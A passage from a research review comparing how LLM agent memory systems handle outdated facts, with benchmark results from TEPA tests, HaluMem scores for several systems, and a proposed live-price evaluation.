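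Last-write-wins did no better than append-only because, in this test, it saved only successful experiences. It replaces an old value when a new one arrives, but after the reversal the agent tried tool A and failed, so it had no success to save. The lesson about tool A stayed in memory, and the agent followed it again on the next task. The method could recover only if the agent happened to succeed with tool B.

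A price lookup doesn't have this problem because the tool returns the new price directly. Zhou and colleagues tested this simpler case on 300 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that states each new fact in the text. TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. This suggests that replacing the old value is enough for prices and versions, if results arrive in the right order and are stored under the right key. Counting failures is more useful for facts that no tool reports, such as the fact that an interface silently ignores a renamed field.

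Retiring old values also failed in some conditions. On a very long version of the benchmark, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35.0%. On questions that required several linked facts, TEPA scored 4% and append-only memory scored 8%. These tests had only 20 to 100 questions each. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tested new lessons before using them did about as well as no memory at all, so its main benefit was avoiding harm.

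TEPA also depends on correct keys. When the researchers corrupted 20% of them, its success rate during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%, still far above the 29.7% achieved without memory. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in the reversal tests, so the results show how an outdated memory can lead to wrong actions but not how often a model would invent an answer.

### Scores on HaluMem

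HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, separately tests three steps that contribute to a memory system's final answer: extracting the right facts from a conversation, updating them when they change, and answering questions about them correctly.

The medium version contains about 30,000 rounds of dialogue with 20 invented users, whose jobs, health and preferences change over time. It includes 14,948 facts to remember and 3,467 questions. The assistant sometimes mentions a false detail that the user doesn't confirm, to test whether the memory system saves it as a fact. The researchers test each system right after the relevant conversations, so they can see whether an error began with extraction, updating or answering. Human reviewers examined more than half of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the material correct.

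In HaluMem, GPT-4o scored each update and each answer as correct, hallucinated or omitted. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains fabricated or incorrect information, and this includes stale information. In one example, a system is marked as hallucinating because it gives a woman's former job title after her promotion. HaluMem can therefore show whether a system gives fewer wrong answers, but not whether it fabricates less.

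Scores on the same benchmark are available for two later systems. MOSAIC, by Zhao and colleagues, checks new facts for contradictions before saving them. The system in *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps lasting facts, single events and instructions in separate stores. The "wrong share" column below is calculated from the published rates and leaves out updates that a system never attempted.

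| System | Extraction F1 | Updates correct | Updates hallucinated | Wrong share of attempted updates | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 25.1 | 5.2% | 0.55% | 9.6% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Supermemory | 56.9 | 16.4% | 1.15% | 6.6% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Mem0 | 57.3 | 25.5% | 0.45% | 1.7% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 0.42% | 0.9% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
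| MemOS | 79.7 | 62.1% | 0.42% | 0.7% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| MOSAIC | 86.8 | 55.8% | 2.85% | 4.9% | 73.1% | 10.2% |
| MEMGUARD | 94.2 | 70.8% | 0.35% | 0.5% | 59.5% | 16.3% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a low rate of hallucinated updates may only mean that a system attempted few. Memobase, for example, hallucinated only 0.55% of its required updates, but it missed 94% of them and got almost one in ten of the updates it did attempt wrong.

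The longer version of the benchmark, which adds irrelevant conversation, shows the same effect in answers. Mem0's share of hallucinated answers fell from 19.2% to 17.3%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 53.0% to 28.1%, because it left 54.6% of the questions unanswered.

#### Fewer wrong answers, more wrong updates

MOSAIC had the lowest share of hallucinated answers in the table, at 10.2%. It also had the highest share of hallucinated updates, at 2.85%, compared with 0.26–1.15% for the systems in the original study. Zhao and colleagues conclude that MOSAIC needs a more cautious policy for changing stored facts. An incorrect update can do more damage than an incorrect answer, because the agent may reuse the stored value.

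The contradiction check may not have produced the better answers. MOSAIC also extracted more facts than the original systems, and a system with more of the relevant facts has fewer gaps to fill with guesses. MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-plus, while Zhao and colleagues copied the other scores from the original study, which used GPT-4o to answer the questions. On the longer version, MOSAIC hallucinated 9.6% of answers and 3.9% of updates, but those two figures come from different runs.

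More accurate memory updates didn't reliably lead to better answers. MEMGUARD made more correct updates and fewer hallucinated ones than MemOS, but it hallucinated slightly more answers. It used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which could explain the difference. When Ha and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, its extraction score fell from about 94 to 85, so these scores depend heavily on the models and the sample.

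*MemReader* (2026) gives a similar result. Its 4-billion-parameter model made 94.6% of updates correctly and missed only 5.1%, but MemOS still had the most correct answers and the fewest hallucinated ones. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which uses a model to verify each change to the memory, made 46.8% of updates correctly and omitted 48.6%. If the remaining 4.5% or so were hallucinated, that rate is higher than MOSAIC's, so a verification step doesn't guarantee safe updates.

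Ha and colleagues also studied another benchmark, LoCoMo, in which the system answered some questions that had no answer in the conversation. They traced 97.7% of these errors to the system saving incomplete, unsupported or overgeneralised information. A freshness check compares a note with a newer value, so it would miss an invented note if no newer value arrived. Saving a source with every value, and rejecting values without one, would address this kind of fabrication more directly.

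### Live tools and the models of 2026

A limited search of research papers found no test that saved real prices or package versions, waited for them to change, and measured whether a check helped a 2026 frontier model use live tool results. The closest match was *LiveMACE* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 and other recent models traded in changing markets for 30 days with a persistent memory. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but saved only one entry, a rule against buying Bitcoin or Ether near recent highs. Gemini saved 93 entries. These figures don't show whether the models noticed outdated values.

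Some tests with simulated tools use newer models. Tether reports the strongest result from these tests, using GPT-6 Luna, but its verification tool always gave the right verdict. A live price service can return a cached price, omit the tax, or fail to respond.

A developer could run a live test at modest cost by saving 1,000 prices with their sources and dates, looking them all up again nine days later, and keeping both sets of tool results. If prices change once every 30 days on average, about 260 will have changed and 740 will be the same, which is enough to measure both stale answers and false drops. Replaying the saved results would give every method and new model the same test. If an agent gave no stale answers on the 260 changed prices, its highest plausible stale-answer rate on similar prices would be about 1.1%.
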